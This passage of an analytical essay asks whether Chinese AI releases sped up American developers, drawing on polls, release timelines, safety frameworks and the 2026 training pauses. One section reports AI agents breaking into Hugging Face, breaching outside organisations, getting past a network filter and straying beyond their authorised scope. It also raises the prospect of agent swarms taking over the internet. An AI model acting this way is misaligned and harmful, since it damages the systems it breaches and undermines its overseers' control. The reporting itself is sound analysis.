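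R1 caused a panic about American companies' position a year before those companies lost much of their share on OpenRouter. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch between models, so its data probably overstate how quickly ordinary customers switch.

### What the public wants

Even before K3 existed, more Americans thought China was ahead in AI than thought the United States was. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adents between 22 and 28 June 2026 and asked which of the two countries was more advanced in developing AI. Of those surveyed, 36% said China, 12% said the United States, 18% said they were about equal and 33% weren't sure. This is almost the reverse of what CAISI and Epoch AI had measured. The impression isn't new. When GovAI asked Americans in 2018 to rate each country's AI research separately, 52% rated China's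 above average or best in the world, and 46% rated their own country's that highly.

In Pew's results, the groups most likely to believe that China is ahead care least about American leadership. If that belief made people want to race, these groups should care most.

| Group | China is more advanced | US leadership is extremely or very important |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Democratic leaners | 43% | 34% |
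| Republicans and Republican leaners | 30% | 54% |
| Women | 41% | 36% |
| Men | 31% | 50% |

These are group averages, so they don't prove that individuals who think China is ahead care less about leading. They do suggest that party and sex have more effect on the wish to lead than beliefs about who is ahead now.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports more enthusiasm for competition. In spring 2025, a few months after R1, RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate from 0 to 10 how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI, and 72% chose 6 or higher. The same share rated their concern about China becoming the leader at 6 or higher. People who knew more about AI valued American leadership more, but weren't noticeably more or less concerned about China. RAND suggests that concern about China reflects general attitudes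 to the country. If so, a new Chinese model may not change it much.

RAND concluded that the public shares the White House's view of AI as a race the country must win, but respondents could say that leadership mattered without giving anything up for it. Answers look different when the question includes a tradeoff. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if this might mean ceding the lead to China, and more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. Change Research had found similar majorities in March 2025, when most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

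Many voters want the United States both to stay ahead and to regulate AI more strictly, and most choose regulation when they can't have both. Voters who accept in a survey that rules "might" lose the country its lead may feel differently if that actually happens. Some other polls with similar findings also have sponsors with a stake in the result. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll that a coalition of artists' organisations commissioned while campaigning for copyright protection. TIME published an earlier poll from the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation. It found that a large majority of voters were sceptical of racing China without domestic rules.

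The preference for safety extends beyond the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people in all of them preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation. In a 2024 survey of students at two elite Beijing universities, published by the Jamestown Foundation, 85.3% agreed that the government should regulate AI. Neither result shows how people would choose if they thought a rival was about to overtake them.

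### Experiments on racing

Surveys can't show whether talk of a race changes people's minds, because people who hear more of it may differ in other ways. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment, part of the 2018 survey, that comes closer. All respondents read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars. One group read nothing more. The others read one of three short news articles:

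- a call for heavy American investment to stay ahead of China
- a warning, with a quotation from Elon Musk, that the race could increase the risk of catastrophic war
- the same warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people

Respondents then said how far they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

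On average, people agreed weakly with both military investment and cooperation. Their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so someone who wanted to keep up with China was about as likely as anyone else to favour cooperation. The call to stay ahead of China had little effect. Only the article quoting Musk clearly changed opinion, lowering agreement with military investment by 27%. The reason is unclear, because the Hawking article carried the same warning and did not have this effect. Even the comparison group read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment can't show what people would have thought without any race framing.

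People may also behave differently when they have something to lose. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a game where unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but a growing private risk. Fear of falling behind and the opponent's behaviour both contributed to unsafe choices. The experiment varied only the maximum risk, from 10% to 90%, and every pair competed, so it can't show how much more safely participants would have acted without a rival.

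A company's directors have more at stake than these participants and more ways to respond. Alarm could persuade them to skip a month of testing, while a fall in the share price could slow the company down by making it harder to raise money for data centres. Voters who want the US to stay ahead of China could help a president pass a spending bill, while those who want stricter AI rules could help block a bill that loosens them. In each case, someone in a company or in government still has to decide to act differently, and headlines, share prices and polls don't show whether anyone has.

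## What American companies did after foreign releases

Just after technology shares fell in late January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called DeepSeek R1 "an impressive model" and wrote that "we will pull up some releases" (Business Standard, *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*, 2025). On 31 January OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model. This looks like a clear case of an American developer speeding up because of a Chinese one, and it is unusually easy to check against the release timing OpenAI had given before R1 came out. R1 and o3-mini are both general models, although developers could connect o3-mini to outside tools and use it in an agent.

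### Was o3-mini early?

OpenAI unveiled o3-mini and the larger o3 on 20 December 2024. According to Quartz, Altman said the company planned to launch o3-mini around the end of January and the full o3 shortly after. Windows Central's *It's very good* (2025) reported that on 17 January, three days before R1's release, Altman wrote that OpenAI had finalised a version of o3-mini and planned to ship it in "~a couple of weeks", or around 31 January.

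News reports differed on whether DeepSeek's R1 affected the timing of OpenAI's o3-mini release. BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?*, written before the launch, said that the release was due on schedule and not necessarily connected with R1. On launch day, Gulf News' *OpenAI releases cheaper model in wake of DeepSeek* called the timing expected. But SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) cited a WIRED report that OpenAI had brought the date forward in response to R1. OpenAI maintained that it had kept to its original schedule, according to *Reasoning in High Gear*, a newsletter article on the model.

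WIRED and OpenAI could both be right. Software is often late, so OpenAI's managers may have privately expected to release o3-mini after the end of January, then insisted on meeting that date because of R1. In that case R1 prevented a delay, which would still count as competitive pressure. But SiliconANGLE's summary of the WIRED story gives no later date that OpenAI had been working towards, and o3-mini did not come out earlier than the company had publicly said it would. R1 also can't have shortened the outside safety testing, because Altman's post of 17 January thanked the researchers who had already done it.

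Altman didn't say which "releases" he meant. The full o3, which he had promised for shortly after o3-mini, came out late, on 16 April. OpenAI released Operator, its first web-browsing agent, on 23 January, three days after R1, but Bloomberg had reported the previous November that OpenAI planned a January release. That leaves Deep Research, an agent based on o3, which OpenAI launched on 2 February. OpenAI had given no public date for it, so R1 could have moved it forward, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much. Altman also wrote in his post that OpenAI would mostly continue with its existing research plans and that computing power mattered more than ever.

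### Free access and visible reasoning

R1 probably affected who could use o3-mini more than when OpenAI released it. On 17 January it was still unclear whether people without a subscription would get the model. On 23 January Altman announced that they would, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT o3-mini will be free for all* (2025) reported. DeepSeek was already offering R1 free in its app. When OpenAI launched o3-mini, it noted that free users of ChatGPT had never had a reasoning model before (OpenAI, 2025).

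OpenAI also raised the limit for subscribers to its $20-a-month Plus plan, who had been allowed 50 messages a day with the previous small model, o1-mini. On 29 January, Business Today (2025) reported a promise of 100 a day with o3-mini, and two days later OpenAI set the limit at 150. Competition with a free app is a plausible reason for these changes. But OpenAI had also given free users an earlier small model, GPT-4o mini, and o3-mini was cheap to run, so the company might have made it free anyway.

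The evidence is better for visible reasoning. OpenAI had shown users only a summary of its models' intermediate steps, citing competitive advantage as one reason, and had threatened to ban people who tried to extract the rest. R1 showed all of its steps. *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History”* (Sherrer, 2025) reports that when a Reddit user asked on 31 January whether OpenAI would do the same, Altman promised a more detailed version soon, adding "credit to r1 for updating us". OpenAI released it within about a week.

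Unlike the o3-mini launch, this case has a known earlier policy, a change soon after the foreign release, and an executive who credited the rival. OpenAI had kept its models' reasoning hidden even though Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Alibaba's QwQ already displayed theirs. From this rough comparison, R1's popularity seems to have prompted the change.

The change was partial. Jackson (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* that the raw reasoning stayed hidden and that users saw a version OpenAI had simplified and stripped of unsafe material. Kevin Weil, the company's chief product officer, said that showing everything would help competitors with distillation. Competition therefore gave OpenAI reasons both to show more of the reasoning and to keep some of it hidden.

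### OpenAI's return to open weights

In the same Reddit session, Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness and needed a different strategy. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that it was not the company's highest priority. Asked whether DeepSeek had changed his plans for future models, he said OpenAI would produce better ones but keep "less of a lead" than before, as Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reported.

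OpenAI announced on 31 March that it would publish an open-weight language model, its first since GPT-2 in 2019. It released two, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August. Altman said in August that without them the world would mostly have built on Chinese open-source models. According to NDTV, he called this "a factor in our decision" that "loomed large", but not the only one.

The other reasons were commercial, and people in the industry had named them in the spring. In *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* (Goldman, 2025), Naveen Rao of the data company Databricks said he did not see the decision as a big reaction to DeepSeek. A bank may not want customer data to leave its own computers, he said, and a manufacturer may want AI inside machines with no internet connection. OpenAI couldn't serve either with closed models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, later told Semafor that customers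 would rather get everything from one provider and that open models would be good for the company's existing business. OpenAI also had an American rival in Meta, whose Llama models dominated open-weight AI in the West. When Altman announced the plan, he mocked the restrictions in Meta's licence.

OpenAI had previously cited China as a reason to keep its models closed, because Chinese companies might use open ones to improve their own. By the end of March, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, was arguing that American-led AI needed a balance of open and closed models to prevail over China's. Because OpenAI cited the same rival to justify opposite policies, its stated reasons need other evidence to support them. The timing provides some support. Altman described open weights as a low priority eleven days after R1's release, but two months later OpenAI had committed to releasing them. Fortune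 (2025) also described the August release as clearly a strategic response to open-source competition, though OpenAI declined to publish comparisons with DeepSeek or Qwen.

In July 2025 Altman postponed the release of OpenAI's open-weight model for more safety tests, even though Moonshot published the weights of its Chinese model Kimi K2 that same week. If OpenAI had mainly been worried about losing developers to Chinese models, it might have been expected to hurry the release.

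### Prices and spending after R1

Less than two weeks after DeepSeek priced R1 at $2.19 per million output tokens, OpenAI priced o3-mini at $4.40. That was 63% less than the $12 it charged for its previous small model, o1-mini. The larger o1 cost $60.

But OpenAI's prices were already falling fast. The company said it had cut its price per token by 95% since launching GPT-4 in March 2023. At that steady rate, the $12 price of September 2024 would have fallen to about $6.50 by the end of January. The actual price was about a third lower than that. R1 may explain some of the difference, but prices fall in jumps when new models appear, so a single launch price can easily be above or below the trend. OpenAI had also presented o3-mini as the cheaper version of o3 from the start.

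Another response was to learn from the rival. The Information reported in January 2025 that Meta had set up groups of engineers to find out how DeepSeek had cut its costs. This fits Cockburn and Henderson's finding that drug companies did better when their rivals did better.

R1 is unlikely to have caused the large spending plans that American companies announced in early 2025, because budgets of this size take months to prepare. Microsoft said on 3 January, before R1's release, that it expected to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year. Meta announced $60 billion to $65 billion of capital spending for 2025 on 24 January, after R1 but before the market fell, and kept to that figure when it reported its results the following week. In early February Alphabet announced about $75 billion and Amazon about $100 billion.

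R1 could have led developers to spend more on chips because they felt threatened, or less because DeepSeek's low costs suggested they could manage with fewer. Steady budgets could therefore mean that R1 had no effect or that the two effects cancelled out. R1 does not seem to have deterred investors. On the day it launched o3-mini, OpenAI was in talks to raise $40 billion at a valuation of up to $300 billion, and two months later it had raised the full amount at a $300 billion valuation.

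Liu (2026) reported in *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* that Kimi K3 had revived doubts about Silicon Valley's expensive strategy, but that analysts expected demand for computing power to keep rising.

### Agents after Manus, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

American developers were selling their own agents before Manus appeared and had already announced some of their next steps. In January 2025 Altman said that OpenAI would soon give Plus subscribers access to Operator, which was then limited to the $200-a-month plan. If Manus had put OpenAI under pressure, keeping this promise quickly would have been an obvious response. Plus subscribers had to wait until 17 July, when OpenAI combined Operator and Deep Research in ChatGPT agent, more than four months after Manus appeared and nearly six months after the promise.

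OpenAI released a set of tools for building agents on 11 March 2025, five days after Manus launched. It could not have developed the tools in that time, but it might have changed the date of the announcement in response.

The best evidence on GLM-5.2 and K3 is an interview Altman gave to CNBC (2026) on 9 July 2026. GLM-5.2 had come out in June, and K3 came out a week after the interview. OpenAI was making GPT-5.6 generally available, and Altman claimed that it used tokens 54% more efficiently than other models in agentic coding. He attributed this entirely to the effort to reduce cost and increase speed for customers, who had begun to watch their spending on AI. When the interviewer raised Chinese competition, Altman said that Chinese open models were "getting very good" and added, "I think that's fine."

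K3 therefore did not cause the cheaper agentic coding in GPT-5.6, and GLM-5.2 came too late to have had much effect. Altman had reasons to sound relaxed, since OpenAI was considering a stock market listing. Cheap Chinese models may also have influenced OpenAI's decisions through its customers. Companies that know they can get similar code for less will complain about their bills, so OpenAI would experience Chinese competition as customer complaints.

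In July 2026, a standard task cost 2 cents on DeepSeek's V4 Flash and $2.75 on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot unveils AI model, fuelling tech rout*. The article said that Chinese pricing had already put pressure on American developers, but customers were evidently still paying about 140 times as much for the strongest model. This gap suggests that Chinese prices were not forcing American ones down across the market, because that should have made similar work cost similar amounts.

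K3 was a more direct competitor, though at a higher price, and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's second-best model, was the most exposed to it. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* put K3's cost per task at about half that of Opus 4.8. On GDPval v2, a test of agentic office work scored by comparing models' results in pairs, K3 scored 1,668, between Opus 4.8 at 1,600 and Fable 5 at 1,760. On the usual scale for such ratings, K3's work would win about 60% of comparisons with Opus's, and Fable's would win about 63% of comparisons with K3's.

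Taboga claims that American companies responded to K3 with rapid product releases. This may be true, but the o3-mini claim could be tested against an earlier schedule, and he gives no such schedule for these products.

Chinese releases have also become so frequent that almost any American launch now follows one closely. Moonshot unveiled another model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October 2026, with large improvements in repeated coding and tool use. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) compared it with recent models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek as well as American ones. An American release eleven days after a Chinese one was at least a striking coincidence in January 2025, but by late 2026 such short gaps were routine.

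### Meta buys Manus

In December 2025, Meta responded to a foreign agent, Manus, by agreeing to buy the company behind it, Butterfly Effect, for a reported price of more than $2 billion. Meta had no comparable general agent of its own, while OpenAI had been selling one since July. Meta said that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would stop operating in China.

By then Butterfly Effect had moved to Singapore, but its founders were Chinese and had started the work in China. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with the country's rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and told the companies to undo it.

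Meta's purchase of Manus is evidence that Meta valued the start-up, but weaker evidence of pressure from China. Meta was behind other American companies in agents, and buying Manus was a quick way to catch up. If the deal had stood, a foreign advance would have become an American product without anyone having to surpass it. China's decision makes such purchases harder to repeat, so an American company interested in a Chinese agent start-up may now have to compete with it or hire its staff.

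### Pressure from American rivals

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. About two weeks later, the Wall Street Journal and The Information reported, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. He told them to focus on improving ChatGPT and to postpone other projects, including advertising and agents for shopping and health. Competition from an American rival therefore slowed some of OpenAI's work on agents.

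OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December. The Verge had reported that the company originally planned to release it later in the month. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the model but was not why it came out that week. As with o3-mini, the disagreement is about a difference of days or weeks in the release date. But the memo is much better evidence of pressure than Altman's post about R1, because it ordered people to stop some work and start other work.

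Moonshot had released Kimi K2 Thinking twelve days before Gemini 3 and claimed that it beat GPT-5 on some agentic tests, but the reports about the memo attributed the alarm to Google. Nationality may have had little to do with the difference. Google's Gemini app had about 650 million monthly users and competed for ChatGPT's customers, whereas Kimi had few users in the United States. A Chinese app with as many American users might well have caused the same alarm, as DeepSeek's app briefly did.

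Reports of shortened safety testing also mention competition from other American companies. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into one week that May. OpenAI launched the model the day before Google's annual developer conference. According to SiliconANGLE, WIRED's sources said OpenAI had also given up some "experimental rigor" for speed with o1, released in September 2024. Both models came out before DeepSeek's R1.

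In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine new models, down from months. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure, and the newspaper named Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as the competitors. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster. R1, released less than three months earlier, can't have started the hurry but may have added to it without being mentioned.

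### How the claims compare with earlier plans

The table sets the main claims against what the companies had planned or done beforehand.

| Release | Claimed response | Earlier plan | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | o3-mini on 31 January 2025 | End of January | Not early by the public schedule |
| DeepSeek R1 | Free access to o3-mini | None announced | Plausible |
| DeepSeek R1 | More visible reasoning | Summaries only | Well supported |
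| DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 | OpenAI's open-weight models | Low priority in January 2025 | A partial cause |
| DeepSeek R1 | Larger data-centre budgets | Large increases under way | Little sign of an effect |
| Manus | ChatGPT agent in July 2025 | Operator for Plus users "soon" | No sign of acceleration |
| Kimi K3 | Cheaper agentic coding in GPT-5.6 | Released a week before K3 | Not a response |
| Gemini 3 (American) | GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 | Reportedly later in December | Probably early by days or weeks |

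Five of the eight rows concern R1, and most concern OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, comments publicly on rivals far more than most. The reactions of Anthropic and Google may have been stronger or weaker. Public schedules are also only a rough guide to private ones, because a company can announce a cautious date and aim for an earlier one. Executives also choose what to say about rivals with investors and customers in mind. It helped Altman to sound ready to compete the day after the market fell, and it later helped OpenAI to deny that it had rushed.

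Release dates are least useful for judging competitive pressure when a company anticipated its rival's release. DeepSeek released a preview of R1 on 20 November 2024, a month before OpenAI announced that o3-mini was scheduled for the end of January. If the preview led OpenAI to choose January instead of March, then OpenAI moved o3-mini forward in response to Chinese competition, even if it released the model on schedule.

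## Safety commitments and the slowdowns of 2026

In August 2026, a month after Moonshot released Kimi K3, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training. Anthropic stopped some of its work at about the same time. These decisions suggest that American developers could still slow down despite Chinese competition. The pauses followed misconduct by AI agents, but the safety policies behind such decisions cover all of a company's most capable models. Both companies' policies already dealt with the possibility that a rival would be less careful.

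### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the safeguards the company requires for models that could help cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

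The April 2025 version lets OpenAI adjust these requirements if "another frontier AI model developer" releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

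The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents less harm once people can get the same help elsewhere. If anyone could download a model that guided a novice through making a known pathogen, OpenAI's refusal to answer the same questions would stop fewer attacks. A strong Chinese open-weight model could trigger the clause, which names no country. Users can remove the safeguards from such a model, so OpenAI could easily meet the condition that it stay more protective, but the condition on overall risk would be harder to meet.

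Kimi K3's published results probably don't meet the test. A model can count as High in cybersecurity by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", but K3 completed one attack in ten attempts on a simulated network with no active defenders. The clause allows weaker safeguards, not faster research, though a company that needs fewer safeguards can release a model sooner. OpenAI has to announce any such change, so outsiders could see this form of competitive pressure more easily than most.

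Anthropic went further and dropped a pledge. Its earlier policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and to delay models until it had. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company will do alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge because of competition it expected.

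An appendix lists three situations involving "highly capable" models in which rivals affect what Anthropic will do. Anthropic provisionally defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead in building such a model | Delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its significant lead |
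| Every competitor at or near that level has strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a close competitor with weak safety measures. Anthropic has not committed to delay in that case, which is the one that people who worry about a race have in mind.

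The appendix refers to "competitors" without naming a company or country. A Chinese developer could end Anthropic's lead, or could be the one developer near the frontier without strong precautions. But it would count only if it was going to build a highly capable model "soon", which the appendix doesn't define in months. Chinese models were generally about four to seven months behind in 2026, while OpenAI was roughly level with Anthropic, so an American rival would usually determine whether Anthropic had a significant lead.

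The timing gives little reason to think a Chinese release caused the change. Anthropic revised its policy twice in the four months after R1 and kept the pledge both times. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also describes a reason unrelated to rivals. Anthropic had an incentive under the old policy not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, because doing so could trigger expensive precautions or even a pause.

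Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if others did not make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause alone. If the promise was never that firm, Anthropic's behaviour may have changed less than the policy's wording did.

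### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. The table shows what the two companies then stopped. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for success.

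| Company | What stopped | For how long | Reported circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | The Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | The same review of safety |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Breaches during tests |
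| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards | An agent got past a network filter on 20 September |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved, with no fixed period reported | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

The August dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic described its measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported the September pause, which the Associated Press linked to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the shelved release.

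None of these reported reasons concerns China. But a company explaining a security failure has little reason to mention its competitors, so executives may still have discussed China in private.

The incidents also made it hard to carry on. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists others, including a German software wiki that OpenAI's agents took over as a message board and a non-public Australian Medicare portal that they entered. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations of misconduct by its agents. A company whose agents are breaking into government systems has legal and political reasons to stop, even if it worries about its rivals. Parrack calls the pauses "forced" and estimates that, together with failed training runs and the cancelled release, they set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

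OpenAI's own 2025 framework also required it to halt development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.1, would reach that level. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. Kimi K3 had come out three weeks earlier, and some news outlets were still running headlines that China had erased the American lead.

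Neither company stopped selling new models for long. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest training run, and Anthropic had reached Claude Fable 5.2 by late November. The pauses therefore probably delayed later models more than they reduced what customers could buy that autumn.

### Amodei's argument for pacing

In September Anthropic's chief executive proposed something longer and more deliberate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers should slow the improvement of AI so that safety work can keep up, without halting training or technical progress. His case has five steps:

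1. AI has advanced much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. A swarm of agents as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.
2. Extra time would now be useful. In 2023 models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but current ones can.
3. American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they slow down more, Chinese projects will pull ahead.
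4. A Chinese lead would put the United States and the rest of the world in grave danger.
5. Democracies should therefore make their lead as large as possible, to give themselves time to slow down.

On the second step, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But most estimates put the American lead over China at four to seven months. By his reasoning, American companies could safely take that long only if they first widened their lead or China slowed down too. This may be why his plan goes beyond the United States.

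The plan would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

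Admitting evaluators is the only one of these measures that Anthropic committed to without waiting for others. The evaluators could uncover problems that lead to delay, but admitting them doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow its research. Any limit on speed would depend on its rivals. One would expect this from a company under competitive pressure, although the pressure could come from OpenAI as easily as from China.

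According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis supported the proposal. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. President Trump refused to slow down, Kumari (2026) reported in *AI slow down*. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, takes a position close to Amodei's. In GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*, he argues that the United States should build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first.

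The United States could slow down and still widen its lead if it held China back by other means. Amodei favours tighter chip controls, action against distillation and better security at American laboratories. These measures would also help Anthropic against Chinese competitors, and Anthropic has separately urged the United States not to squander its lead in computing power. Amodei's interest in the conclusion doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a reason to examine the third and fourth steps closely.

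The New Indian Express assesses the proposal using a game-theory paper from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The paper models a race between a leader and a follower, whose choices depend on the capability gap, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower speeds up to take advantage. According to the newspaper, Amodei assumes this outcome. In the model, the follower stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply doesn't have that effect. On that view, sharing evidence about incidents such as the Hugging Face attack might do more than export controls to make a joint slowdown possible.

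Widening the lead could also make agreement with China harder. According to Alberto, China's state-run Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to use "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" to curb Chinese AI. Verifying an agreement would be difficult too, because a data centre training a new AI looks the same from the outside as one answering customers' questions.

### How large a lead is enough?

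The weakest part of Amodei's argument may be the instruction to make the lead "as large as possible", because it sets no point at which companies should stop widening the lead and start using it. Qian found nobody in Washington who could name such a point, and she concluded from American policies that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". She argues that without one, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

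Qian thinks anxiety about China persists because people add other supposed Chinese advantages to the measured gap in models. She calls these arguments the "but China" bundle. Three of them concern the ingredients of AI:

- **Talent.** Prominent researchers have returned to China, including Moonshot's founder. But of 100 Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much.
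- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and the shortage of chips remains the tighter limit.
- **Data.** China has large stores of surveillance and internet data. But developers in both countries do their initial training on largely the same web pages, of which only about 1.1% are in Chinese. More of the progress now comes from later training on specialised tasks, and Chinese laboratories still buy data for that.

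Her evidence on data is the most persuasive. She cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that training after the initial stage used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would use 55% by late 2026, while the share for initial training would fall from 67% to 7%. A large supply of raw text therefore gives a country less of an advantage than it would have given two years earlier.

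The evidence on talent is less conclusive. The figure of 87 covers people who had already left China, so it leaves out those who never went abroad, and DeepSeek is known for training its researchers in China. Qian also points out that DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025. But if so few people can stay within months of the frontier, a small staff may not be much of a handicap. Qian still seems right on the narrower claim that talent, which moves slowly between countries, is unlikely to decide who leads during a slowdown of a few months.

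The bundle also includes arguments that China will win through commercial use, open-weight models and the spread of AI through its economy. These arguments matter to an American company that could lose customers, even if they are weak evidence that China is about to build the most capable model.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions the fourth step of the argument, that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues. But he says Amodei does not fully show how a small advantage in models would become military domination, and asks which capabilities count, by how much, and for how long. If a two-month lead had little military value, losing it for two months would matter less, and American companies could slow down for longer than Amodei allows.

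### What a slowdown would cost

In his third step, Amodei treats the lead as a fixed number of months that a slowdown uses up. Parrack rejects this view. He estimates the American advantage in computing power at about nine to one and argues that it is worth more than a few months' lead in research.

His calculation starts with a leading American laboratory that has 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one. He estimates that the American laboratory can do research only about 1.9 times as fast, because extra chips bring diminishing returns. It could therefore match the Chinese laboratory's pace with part of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers. At the national level, if China put half its computing power into research and each American laboratory matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much computing power left for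 running AI as China would.

Parrack considers several ways this could fail, including a pooling of Chinese computing power, a collapse of export controls, and theft. China could make up months in a day by stealing a model's parameters, and he cites RAND's judgement that American laboratories are not on course to protect themselves from a state. He considers this a reason to slow down and improve security, because a lead is not worth much if China can steal it.

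Chinese progress might also slow if American progress did. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who ride close behind the leader to save effort. They train on American models' outputs (distillation), copy proven methods and wait for expensive training data to become cheap. The article starts from an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. By that estimate, the Americans should be about 13 months ahead, but distillation closes about 6.5 months of that gap.

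If American companies kept each new model to themselves for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to learn from older ones, so the real gap might hardly change. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra had this side effect, because outside developers cannot train on the outputs of an unreleased model. By contrast, ChinaTalk expects limits on research to use up some, but not all, of the US lead.

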